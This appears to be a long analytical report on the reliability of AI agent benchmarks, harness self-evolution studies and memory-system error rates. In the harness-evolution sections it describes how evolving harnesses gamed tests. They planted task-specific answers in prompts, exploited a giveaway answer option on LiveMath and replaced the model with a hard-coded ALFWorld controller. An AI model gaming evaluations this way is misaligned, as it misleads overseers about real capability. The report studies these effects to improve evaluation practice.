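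Model rankings on two benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, were often no more alike than rankings on benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, even when they tested the same concept. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, were closer to rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. A model could therefore probably improve its BBQ accuracy by getting better at reasoning, without becoming less biased.

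A correlation between two benchmarks, whether strong or weak, is not enough to show that either measures what it claims to measure. Unrelated benchmarks can correlate strongly because large, recent models tend to do better at everything. A weak correlation may mean that one benchmark is bad, or that two sound benchmarks define "refusal" or "bias" differently. Desai and colleagues also point out that hardly any benchmark has been validated well enough to serve as the standard for the others.

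Benchmark scores can also agree because the benchmarks share a method. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. A shared harness would probably have the same effect on agent benchmarks. If several benchmarks use a harness that suits one model, that model will do well on all of them, and the agreement will look like evidence of a general ability. Running the benchmarks in different harnesses would help separate the effect of the harness from general ability.

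### Validity changes between versions

A benchmark that passes every check at release can still deteriorate later. Terminal-Bench (2025) justified version 2.0 partly by citing a version 1.0 task that required downloading a YouTube video. YouTube keeps changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next.

Six months later, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine tasks relied on something on the internet that had changed since the developers built them. Eight didn't allow enough computing resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently, a problem related to the memory limits that Anthropic had studied. Other tasks had instructions that didn't match the tests. In one, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests were written for Spark SQL, a different SQL dialect.

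Most of the tested systems scored higher on version 2.1 than on 2.0. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1%, with no change to the model or the harness. Some tasks that no system had solved proved solvable, and every task in version 2.1 has at least one success. If researchers compared one model's score on 2.0 with a later model's score on 2.1, they would count the effect of these repairs as progress in AI.

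Repairs like these probably remove more faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. Many of the corrections began as user reports, and users have more reason to report a good solution that fails than a task that their agent passes too easily. The developers did give some attention to tasks that are too easy to pass, since the dataset's page on Harbor, which distributes the benchmark, lists protection against reward hacking among the aims of the changes. The number of modified tasks on that page is 26 rather than 28.

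Version 2.1 was also short-lived. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page now marks the benchmark as archived, with GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness leading the leaderboard at 87.4%. Sediqin and colleagues had already moved to version 4.0, which has 66 tasks. A Terminal-Bench score without a version number could therefore come from any of several different tests.

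## How much of a self-improvement gain is improvement?

A self-improvement gain can mislead even when the scorer is accurate and every task is sound, because the later score belongs to a version chosen for doing well on those same tasks. Most recent work leaves the model's weights unchanged and has a model rewrite the harness, which researchers call harness evolution. Changing the harness can move a score by several points, so improvement is possible, but it is harder to tell how much of a reported gain would remain on new tasks and at the same cost.

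### The usual loop

Researchers start with a simple harness and a fixed group of tasks, the search set. An agent attempts every task. A model then reads the records of those attempts, works out why some failed and edits the harness. The agent attempts the same tasks again with the edited harness, and after a set number of rounds the researchers keep the version that scored highest.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE), Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind for ten rounds on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The starting harness gave the model only a command line. GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, diagnosed the failures and edited the harness. It could change the prompt, the tools, the long-term memory and the code that runs between the model's steps, but not the scorer or the model's settings. The score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex harness.

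For each edit, GPT-5.4 also had to predict which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break. Its predicted fixes were correct 33.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for tasks picked at random from the 89. This comparison makes the predictions look better than they were, because only failed tasks can be fixed, and a random pick among those would probably have been right 20–25% of the time. GPT-5.4 predicted only 11.1% of the tasks that got worse.

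In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each model again edits its own harness, but the loop keeps an edit only if the number of successes rises on at least one of two groups of tasks and falls on neither. The model groups its failures by cause and drafts several small edits. It sees records from the first group of tasks, called "held-in", but never from the second, called "held-out".

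Three models each went through this loop on three benchmarks, and scores rose on both groups in all nine cases. On Terminal-Bench 2, the overall score rose from 42.2% to 53.9% for MiniMax M2.5, from 18.0% to 36.7% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and from 46.1% to 57.0% for GLM-5. GLM-5 made the largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, where agents work across several simulated apps. Many of the surviving edits look generally useful, such as telling the agent to create the required output file early or not to repeat a failed command unchanged.

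The nine-for-nine result is weaker than it sounds, because the rule rejects any edit that lowers either total. The "held-out" tasks therefore help decide which edits survive, so they are a validation set, not an independent test. Some of the gains are also tiny. GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on the held-out SWE-bench tasks is one extra success in 66 attempts. On Terminal-Bench, the percentages imply only 21 held-out tasks. But selection can't plausibly explain GLM-5's rise from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 held-out AppWorld tasks.

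### How a score can rise without a better harness

Reporting the best-scoring version of a harness inflates the gain, because selection favors lucky runs. The hypothetical agent described earlier has a score on 89 tasks that varies by about 2.8 points from run to run, or 2.0 points with two attempts per task. Suppose a loop tests ten versions of the harness with two attempts per task, and none is better than the original. The best of the ten will score about 3 points above its true level on average, and the researchers will report that as a gain. If AHE's reported score is the one that was used to select the winning version, luck of this size would account for about 40% of its 7.3-point gain.

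Rerunning the winner would remove that luck but wouldn't show whether the harness had adapted to the particular tasks. As *RRSI* (2026) points out, each new version depends on results from the same tasks in earlier rounds. The edits can therefore fit those 89 tasks more and more closely without helping on other tasks.

An evolved harness can also score higher because it makes more attempts. If a model has an even chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the harness lets it try five times and submit whichever answer passes the tests, it will succeed about 97% of the time. Using more computation on each task without changing the model is called test-time scaling, and it can be worthwhile. But the original harness could also have made five attempts, without any evolution.

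Finally, the edits can contain answers to specific tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task that requires counting the tokens in a dataset. After the agent failed, the model revising the harness added the dataset's structure and the correct tokenizer setting to the prompt. These facts are useless for any other task, but with them in the prompt the agent passed this one in three of the next four rounds.

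### Evolution against plain repetition

Wang and colleagues tested whether harness evolution does better than simpler methods with the same number of attempts. They used AHE's starting harness on the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1 and allowed every method five attempts per task. Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts and picks one. Sequential refinement shows the model its previous attempt and lets it try again. Harness evolution runs the AHE loop for five rounds over all the tasks. A variant they call harness scaling has the model revise the harness separately for each task.

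The experiment was run both with access to the benchmark's tests and without them, in which case the model had to judge its own work. The table shows average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini over two runs.

| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
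| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness unchanged. GPT-5.4 lost the most, falling from 75.3 to 69.7. Parallel sampling helped all three models, even though each had to choose among its own five answers.

With tests, parallel sampling scores 82.0 and harness evolution scores 69.7, but these two numbers measure different things. Parallel sampling has the same score in both columns because the tests pick the answer, so its 82.0 is a pass@5 score. Tests can pick the answer on a benchmark, but someone who wants a new program written doesn't usually have a finished set of tests for it. A harness has to work on tasks that nobody has graded yet.

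The same table has two fairer comparisons. On single attempts, the evolved harness scored 69.7 and the initial one 67.6, a gain of 2.1 points on the tasks used for the search. On pass@5, parallel sampling scored 82.0 and harness evolution 79.0. Nearly all of that 3-point difference comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 74.1% of the tasks by sampling and 64.6% by evolution. With GPT-5.4, evolution led 89.3 to 87.1. So five attempts in five successive harnesses were about as good as five in the original harness for the two stronger models, and the edits added little beyond the extra attempts.

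Whether two methods use the same budget also depends on how many tasks people run afterwards. Parallel sampling needs five attempts on every future task. Harness evolution used 445 attempts for the search, but each new task then needs only one. Over 1,000 later tasks, sampling would take 5,000 attempts and harness evolution 1,445, including the search. A reusable harness could be the better choice even if it scored a little lower than sampling, but it would still have to score higher than the harness people already had.

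### The held-out test

Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. On the test tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 63.3 to 64.5, GPT-5.4's stayed at 72.1 and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 54.4 to 53.0. The average score was 63.2 before and after.

This is the most direct evidence against the AHE gain, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out an improvement of several points. If outcomes vary between runs as much as in the invented example, the change for one model has a standard error of about 4.5 points. For the average of three models, the standard error is 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 points either way. For GPT-5.4 alone, the interval includes AHE's original 7.3 points. These estimates account only for variation between runs, not for the choice of tasks.

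The loop also had less to work with than in the original study. It ran for five rounds instead of ten, with one attempt per task instead of at least two, and had access to only 45 tasks. Wang and colleagues had switched off a component that looks for ideas in outside sources, because it might have imported a harness already tuned to the benchmark. The loop selected its final version using 10 validation tasks, where a single lucky success adds 10 points. But doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help. The held-out score went from 63.3 to 63.0.

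The result is best read as finding no evidence of a gain that the original study should have checked for. It rules out a large general improvement under these conditions, but a longer search on more tasks might still produce a small one.

### Games where revision helped

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. They let the model revise the harness separately for each game while playing it, within a budget of 2,000 game actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could keep notes, and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools and instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three conditions.

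The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because with Opus 4.8 the fully revisable harness beat the fixed one on 19 games and lost on four. The gain also did not come from a weak starting point, since the fixed harness was already specialised for visual games and plain Claude Code scored about the same.

In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols but misread their shapes. With notes alone, it solved one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote a program that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and solved all six levels in 256 actions. Across the 25 games, Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them about 130 times. Adding the ability to write tools has less room to help on Terminal-Bench, because a model with a command line can already write whatever program it needs.

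The scoring rule enlarges the difference. An agent's score on a level is the ratio of the human player's number of actions to the agent's, squared, up to a cap, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person earns a quarter of the credit. The number of levels Opus 4.8 completed rose by 38%, from 4.5 to 6.2 out of an average of 7.3. That is still a large gain, but the score rose by 79%.

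Both methods also had the same limit on game actions, but reasoning, writing tools and running them did not count toward it, so the revisable harness may have used much more computation. In a second experiment, on five long simulation games from the EdgeBench benchmark, both methods had 12 hours, including any time spent on the harness. The gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. The stricter limit may explain only part of the difference, because the games also differed.

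These harnesses improved play in the game the model wrote them for. That is a legitimate result on a benchmark of adaptation to unfamiliar games, but building one harness that also works better on the next game is a different achievement.

### Splitting a gain into parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution*, or HDA, is a method for estimating where a gain came from. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, compare four scores on the search set:

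- S(H₀), the score of the initial harness;
- S(H_scale), the score of the initial harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses;
- S(H_evolved), the score of the evolved harness;
- S(H_neutral), the score of the evolved harness after the researchers have removed any shortcuts they found.

The gain then has three parts:

T = S(H_scale) − S(H₀), the part that extra computation can reproduce;

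O = S(H_evolved) − S(H_neutral), the part that depends on shortcuts, which they call overfitting;

G = S(H_neutral) − S(H_scale), the remainder.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initial harness scores 40, or 46 when given as much computation as the evolved harness. The evolved harness scores 70, or 52 without the shortcuts. Of the 30-point gain, T = 46 − 40 = 6 points come from extra computation, O = 70 − 52 = 18 come from shortcuts, and G = 52 − 46 = 6 are possible general improvement. A paper that reported only the 30-point gain would overstate the possible general improvement by a factor of five.

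An analysis agent finds the shortcuts and sets up the matched comparison, and a person reviews both. Ding and colleagues treat O as a lower bound, because some shortcuts may go unnoticed, and G as an upper bound on real improvement. The bounds aren't strict. Removing a shortcut can damage the rest of a harness built around it, which would make O too large. Extra attempts may also help the initial harness more than they help a better one, which would make T too large.

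They applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method. The evolution methods were AHE; SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions; and Meta-Harness, in which a stronger model rewrites the harness code. In 21 combinations, the gain on the search set was statistically significant. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of those gains and extra computation for 14%, leaving 32% that neither explains.

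These averages depend on the choice of benchmarks. The following shares are averages of the published results for each one:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Significant gains | Shortcuts (O) | Extra computation (T) | Remainder (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text simulation | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | Multiple-choice research mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
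| CREATE | Generating varied associations | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Code repair | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 gains, and both are easy to exploit, so the overall 54% is not an estimate for harness evolution in general.

### A controller that never called the model

The most extreme shortcut appeared on ALFWorld, where an agent might have to heat a tomato and put it on a table. Claude Opus 4.8 evolved a harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. The code grew from 66 lines to 503, and success on the search set reached 100%. The new harness contained a table of likely places for each object, fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning, and rules that chose every action without ever calling Qwen.

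This controller also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, because those games follow the same rules and keep objects in similar places. The improvement is real by the usual standard of a held-out test, and it is both real and cheap for someone who only needs to solve ALFWorld. But it shows nothing about how well Qwen can plan with a better harness, because the improvement came from a program that Opus wrote for a simulator it may already have known about from its training.

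Many LiveMath questions include an option saying that one of the other answers is true but that a stronger result can be proved. This option appears in 21 of the 35 search-set questions and is correct every time. AHE, SkillOpt and Meta-Harness all found this pattern. It also holds in the held-out questions, so exploiting it raises scores on an ordinary held-out test too. With its Meta-Harness version, Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that include the option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its total of 60% would look respectable unless the two groups were scored separately.

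CREATE rewards a model for producing many good and varied answers, and the loops that could change the control flow added model calls to get more answers. One Meta-Harness version made 20 model calls per question. AHE raised the average from 1.04 calls to 2.46, and extra computation accounted for 75% of its gain. SkillOpt couldn't add calls, and neither of its two runs on CREATE produced a significant gain.

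### The stronger case of SWE-bench

SWE-bench offers fewer such shortcuts, and most of the gains there remained after the corrections. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose by 33.3 points on the search set, and 94% of that gain remained. Its new harness caught replies that the software couldn't parse into an action, a general fault worth fixing anywhere.

The harness for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, warned the model when a command had failed to change any file, which should help on most programming tasks. It also told the model to trim any patch that added 12 or more lines. This rule was a guess about the benchmark, made because successful patches in the search set were usually short. Removing only that rule reduced the gain by 23%.

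A large remainder doesn't guarantee improvement. For Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts and no extra computation, so they assigned 100% of the gain to G. Both evolved harnesses then scored below the initial one on 50 held-out tasks. The search set had only 48 tasks, so the original gains of 8.3 and 12.5 points were four and six tasks. The formulas have no term for lucky selection, so if nobody finds a shortcut, they count gains from luck as part of G. The significance test doesn't correct for lucky selection either if it treats the winning version as the only candidate.

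Using a separate validation set to choose the version raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 Meta-Harness combinations and lowered it in the other 6. The average held-out score rose by 8.5 points on SWE-bench but only 0.8 on LiveMath, where the validation questions contain the same giveaway option.

In this study, with Claude Opus 4.8 in both roles, AHE gained 48.6 points on LiveMath, all of them from the giveaway option, and none on SWE-bench.

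### Transfer to other tasks and models

An improved harness should also help on tasks outside its search set. Lin, Liu and colleagues moved their evolved harness from Terminal-Bench to SWE-bench Verified without further changes. The success rate rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, a gain of two tasks out of 500. The agent also used 12% fewer tokens, so the harness seems to have become more efficient, but these results are hardly evidence that it made GPT-5.4 better at programming.

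The paper also tested the harness with other models, and all five comparisons showed gains, from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 at two other reasoning settings to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Because these were new runs, they make it less likely that the original gain was only selection luck. But the models attempted the same 89 tasks used in the search, so any advice fitted to those tasks would have helped them too. The paper concludes from its two transfer tests that the harness contains general engineering experience, but only the SWE-bench test used new tasks, and it found almost no gain.

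*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) shows more about how far a gain transfers. It describes a harness that was evolved for four rounds on three system optimisation tasks and then kept fixed. The gain was largest on those three tasks. It remained on other system optimisation tasks, including with a different model, but there was no clear gain on unrelated work. A gain this narrow might still be enough for a company that does only one kind of work.

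The gain also depends on which model uses the new harness. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated the model that writes the edits from the model that works with them. They scored each task before the editing model could learn from it, so no edit could contain the answer to the task being scored. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B started at 20.7% and gained at most 19.3 points. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained at most 2.6 points, and Qwen3-32B started at 3.6% and gained at most 4.4.

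Strong models already solved many of the tasks, while the weakest often didn't use the help. On SkillsBench, a second benchmark, Qwen3-32B loaded one of the saved instructions in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. Even when Qwen3-32B loaded instructions, it often failed to follow them. A loop tested on one mid-level model can therefore show a gain that neither a stronger nor a weaker model would get. These figures are also slightly high because each is the best result from three editing models.

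The choice of editing model mattered much less. Average gains from the best and worst of seven editors differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and on SkillsBench the small Qwen3.5-9B produced a larger gain than Opus 4.6. Differences of that size are close to noise, so the ranking of editors means little. The similar gains suggest that the lessons in these experiments were simple enough for a small model to write down.

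### Does the gain last?

A single before-and-after comparison can overstate an agent's improvement if the second measurement happens to catch a high point in its performance. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked agents through 20 rounds of learning in chess, Go and Hex, and 40 in the computer game NetHack. After each round, the agent could revise its saved tools, strategies and notes. In the board games, it was then tested in separate games whose records and results it could not study. In NetHack, it played ten new games at each checkpoint, which supplied both the score and the material for the next revision.

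They define plasticity as the gain on held-out games per unit of learning cost:

P = (S_T − S₀) / C_T,

where S₀ is the score at the start, S_T the score after T rounds, and C_T the money spent on practice and revision up to then. An agent that rises from 20 to 50 points for $500 has a plasticity of 60 points per $1,000. Because this number falls if an agent keeps spending after it has stopped improving, the main results use the cost of reaching 90% of the estimated total rise.

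Some gains were large and lasting. On the harder chess setting, Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five checkpoints, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%. Each starting score comes from only 12 games, but each final average covers 60. GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and ended at 36.9%. Fable 5 ended up strongest, but Sol improved more per dollar. Averaged over the three board games, Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, compared with 57 for Fable 5. These figures depend on what each company charges for its model.

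Other agents stayed level or got worse. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially in Go until the last checkpoint, when a faulty tool made its score collapse. A study that stopped one round earlier would have reported a success. In NetHack, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score from about 2,000 to 6,000, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which was very efficient at board games, fell from about 570 to 420. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) found no gain in NetHack with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although the same method raised the model's scores in several easier games. A model apparently has to play well enough to learn from its failures.

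Gains also tended to shrink against stronger opponents. In Go, Fable 5 rose from 20% to 80% against opponents of the usual strength and from 0% to 50% against stronger ones. But in Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol improved more against the stronger opponents.

These agents learned, in part, to write software that plays for them. One Fable 5 agent wrote its own chess engine, then improved its handling of checks, repeated positions and endgames after losing games. The engine resembles the ALFWorld controller, but it searches for a good move in any position it meets, and the agent built it from its own experience without a stronger model's help. This is a real improvement at chess, but it is less clear how much of it came from experience. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the value of feedback from that of the extra computation. An agent given the same time to work on its engine, with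 no games to study, might also have improved.

### Controls for a self-improvement gain

The basic control is to use different tasks for searching, for choosing a version and for the final test, and to run the final test once. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) reports separate gains on the tasks used for evolution, on unseen tasks from the same dataset and on other datasets. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each training batch from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work across all of them, and tests on five other benchmarks left out of the first stage. The test tasks have to differ from the earlier ones in construction as well as content, or a flaw like LiveMath's giveaway option will inflate the final score too.

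The held-out set also has to be large enough. With the run-to-run variation assumed above, an evaluator who runs each harness twice needs about 220 held-out tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks in total. Running each harness five times would reduce the requirement to about 90 tasks, but extra runs don't reduce the chance variation from which tasks are in the test.

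The initial harness should get the same computation per task as the evolved one, measured in tokens or money. If it uses that computation to produce several answers, the choice among them should use only information available in practice. A paper that claims evolution saves money should include the cost of the search and state how many future tasks that cost is spread over.

How much a gain means also depends on the starting point. AHE gained 7.3 points over a bare command line, and its lead over Codex was 5.1 points. A loop that starts from almost nothing can score well by rediscovering features that every commercial harness already includes. Starting from a strong harness, as Wang and colleagues did for the games, tests whether the loop can find anything new.

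Researchers should then read the evolved harness, because the scores don't reveal the ALFWorld controller or the LiveMath rule, which are obvious in the code or the instructions. They can disable suspicious parts and measure again, or try to keep them out from the start, as *HarnessCompass* (2026) does by restricting the search to edits that don't refer to particular tasks.

Researchers can show that one finished harness is better than another by testing both on new tasks, but to show that a method improves agents, they have to run the whole search several times, because each search may end with a different harness and a different gain. AHE's 77.0% came from a single search.

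## What does a memory error rate depend on?

Some agents improve by saving notes on past work, and many chat assistants save facts about their users. A memory system is the software that writes, stores and returns these notes. Developers usually test it with questions about earlier conversations and report the share of right answers. A system that gets 81% right has an error rate of 19%, but some of those errors may not be memory failures, because the rate also depends on the model that writes the answers, its prompt, the judge and the answer key.

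### From a conversation to a verdict

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) gives the example of Barbara, a user who tells an assistant about a promotion to Senior Researcher. When later asked for Barbara's job title, the assistant answers "Lead Research Scientist". The answer alone doesn't show what caused the error, because the fact had to pass through several steps.

The system first has to write the fact to memory. It may skip the fact, or store something the assistant said that the user never confirmed. It then has to update existing entries, here by replacing Barbara's old title. *UNI-MEM* (Xia, Tang et al., 2026) describes two memory managers that had both wrongly recorded that a speaker called Jolene was married. After Jolene corrected this, one manager changed the old entry. The other added a new entry and kept the old one, so its memory held contradictory entries.

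For each question, the system retrieves a limited number of entries, often 10 or 20, usually by how similar they are to the question. The right entry can be in the store but rank too low to be retrieved. A language model then writes an answer from the retrieved entries, and it can overlook the right one or misread a date. Finally, a judge compares the answer with a reference answer, and either the judge or the reference can be wrong.

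Suppose a question needs a single fact. Let w, u, r and g be the chances that writing, updating, retrieval and answering succeed, each given that the earlier steps did. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the share of correct answers is

a = w × u × r × g.

If the success rates for writing, updating, retrieval and answering are all 0.9, the true accuracy a is about 0.66. With a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the measured accuracy would be 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.66, or about 73%. The published error rate would then be 27% and the true one 34%, although each step fails only 10% of the time. A system with a retrieval rate of 66% and no errors in the other three steps would get about the same score, but its developers would need to fix only retrieval.

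### Scoring each stage

HaluMem separately scores how well a system writes memories, updates them and answers questions. It has 3,467 questions and 20 simulated users, whose conversations contain 14,948 labelled facts. After each session that contains labelled facts, the evaluator compares what the system stored with what it should have stored. The table gives failure rates, in percent, on the medium-length version, where user histories average about 160,000 tokens.

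| System | Facts not stored | Stored entries inaccurate | Updates missed | Updates wrong | Questions answered wrongly | Questions not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 25.9 | 40.5 | 37.5 | 0.42 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Mem0 | 57.1 | 39.1 | 74.0 | 0.45 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Supermemory | 58.5 | 39.2 | 82.5 | 1.15 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Zep | – | – | 52.3 | 0.42 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
| Memobase | 85.5 | 67.7 | 94.3 | 0.55 | 30.0 | 34.7 |

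Someone could truthfully report Mem0's error rate as 0.45%, 19%, 39%, 57% or 74%, depending on which failures they count and whether they divide by labelled updates, questions, stored entries or labelled facts. The 0.45% figure is the most misleading. Mem0 got few updates wrong because it made few, and about 1.7% of those it made were wrong.

A rate that counts only omissions favours systems that store everything. MemOS missed the fewest facts, but it stored 71,793 entries, compared with 16,291 for Mem0. The conversations contain distractors, which are false statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. MemOS excluded only 45% of these from its memory, while Memobase, which stored far fewer of the facts, excluded 81%.

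A system's answers can also degrade less than its memory. In the long version, irrelevant dialogue extends each history to about a million tokens. Mem0 stored 43% of the labelled facts in the medium version and 3% in the long one, while its share of correct answers fell from 53% to 28%. Evidently, many questions can be answered without most of the facts in memory.

The scores don't fully separate the stages. Retrieval has no score of its own, so a retrieval failure counts as an answering failure. It can also count as a missed update, because the evaluator looks for each update in only the ten most relevant entries. GPT-4o did the scoring, and people who checked 700 sessions rated 95.7% of the labels as correct. Several of the researchers also helped develop MemOS, the system with the best answers.

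On the same benchmark, one of the models in *MemReader* (2026) stored 96.6% of the facts and made 94.6% of the updates correctly, far better than any system in the table. MemOS still had the highest share of correct answers.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

A question-answering benchmark that records which parts of the conversation contain the evidence can help show whether an error came from writing to memory or retrieving from it. Xia and colleagues take a question that the system got wrong and give the answer model the stored entries that came from those parts, bypassing retrieval. If the model then answers correctly, the information was in memory and retrieval failed. If it still answers incorrectly, they attribute the error to the writing stage, though the model may have misread good entries.

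They also swapped parts between two versions of the same memory manager, one from before training and one from after. On LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark of questions about long conversations, the untrained manager had an error rate of 23.4%. Using the trained manager's retrieval lowered it to 18.9%, using its stored memories lowered it to 15.2%, and using both lowered it to 11.2%. In this case, improving the stored memories helped more than improving retrieval.

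*Memory-R2* (2026), which trains a model to write and edit memories, measures missing evidence directly. Its memory failure rate is

M-Fail = Σ |E_q \ M| / Σ |E_q|,

where E_q is the set of conversation turns needed for question q, M is the set of turns with an entry in memory, and E_q \ M is the set of needed turns without one. For the main system, M-Fail was 6.7% and the answer-level error rate 12.9%. In a variant that used separate models for extracting facts and managing them, M-Fail was 33.0% but the answer-level error rate only 21.1%. A third of the evidence was missing, yet only a fifth of the answers were marked wrong. Perhaps other turns repeated some of the facts, the answer model guessed well, or the judge was lenient. M-Fail also misses some errors, since a turn counts as stored even if its entry leaves out the detail that the question needs.

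*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the memory store directly. An agent helps 50 simulated users with ordinary tasks, during which each user may reveal some of 31 hidden facts, such as a preference for blunt feedback. A model then tries to reconstruct the facts, first from the whole store and then from the five entries the memory system retrieves for each fact. A judge grades each reconstruction from 0 to 1. The memory system Mem0 scored 0.613 with its whole store and 0.473 with five entries, which means much of the information it had stored was hard to retrieve.

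The audit also separates facts that a system lost from facts that never came up. A-Mem failed to recover 600 of the 1,550 facts from its whole store, an error rate of 38.7%. An LLM judge decided that the task was unlikely to bring up 45 of the 600, and it found too little evidence of another 55 in the conversation. Excluding these 100 facts from both the failures and the total lowers the error rate to 34.5%. This adjustment is approximate, because human reviewers agreed with 71 of the 86 decisions they checked about what users had disclosed.

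### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Most published memory scores come from two question-answering benchmarks. LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024) contains ten conversations between pairs of people, spread over several months. According to *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing conversational systems, the conversations average 616 turns and about 15,600 words, and there are 1,986 questions in total. Some questions need one passage, some combine several, some are about dates, and some call for general knowledge. Memory papers often leave out the remaining questions, which are adversarial.

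Researchers score LoCoMo answers either by their word overlap with a reference answer or by having an LLM judge mark them correct or wrong, and the choice can reverse a ranking. *Memory-R2* tested two answer models on the same stored memories, a small one trained for the task and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The small model scored higher on word overlap, 50.6 to 49.7, but the judge marked more of the larger model's answers correct, 87.1% to 81.0%. Short answers that copy the reference's wording do well on word overlap, while a judge can also accept a longer paraphrase.

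LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. The questions cover details from a single session, information combined from several sessions, facts that later changed, and timing. Some questions have no answer in the history, and the system should decline to answer them. An LLM judge marks the answers. In the popular S version, each history has about 115,000 tokens. The Oracle version includes only the sessions with the evidence, so it mostly tests reading.

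Many current models can read between 200,000 and a million tokens at once, enough to take in a whole LoCoMo conversation or LongMemEval-S history together with the question. They then don't need to write, update or retrieve memories. *UniDial-EvalKit* reports that Qwen-3.6-27B scored 66.8 on LoCoMo with the full conversation and between 34.4 and 47.8 with each of four memory systems, so a developer could improve a LoCoMo score by removing the memory system.

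Memory systems may still be cheaper than giving the model the full history, and they are necessary once the history no longer fits in the context window. Each system in the comparison could return only ten entries, and the best one found about 35% of the turns that contained the evidence. On PersonaMem, which tests whether a model remembers a user's profile and preferences, two of the four systems did better than the full history.

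Memory systems can also help when the full history fits in the model's context window. In a test by the software company Mastra, GPT-4o scored 60.2% on LongMemEval-S with the full history and 84.2% with Mastra's memory system. The history nearly filled GPT-4o's 128,000-token window, and condensing it probably made it easier to use. This gain doesn't show how the system would cope with ten years of conversations. A fairer test of memory would use histories longer than the window or limit how much text the model may read for each answer. It would also report the full-history score where possible.

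### The prompt that asks for the answer

HippoRAG is a memory system that links stored facts in a graph and has its own prompt for turning retrieved entries into an answer. *UniDial-EvalKit* tested it with that prompt and with one used for all memory systems.

| Answer model | Prompt | PersonaMem | LoCoMo | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-27B | HippoRAG's own | 22.58 | 24.99 | 19.64 |
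| Qwen-3.6-27B | Common | 74.36 | 47.84 | 20.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | HippoRAG's own | 77.42 | 29.17 | 22.62 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Common | 78.78 | 47.98 | 23.35 |

Qwen's error rate on PersonaMem fell from 77% to 26% when only the final prompt changed. Gemma's barely changed, so HippoRAG must have been supplying useful entries all along. Qwen probably failed to give its answers in the required form, since the repair is described as normalising the output format. On LoCoMo both models gained about 20 points, while on MemoryCode, a coding benchmark, neither gained more than about one point.

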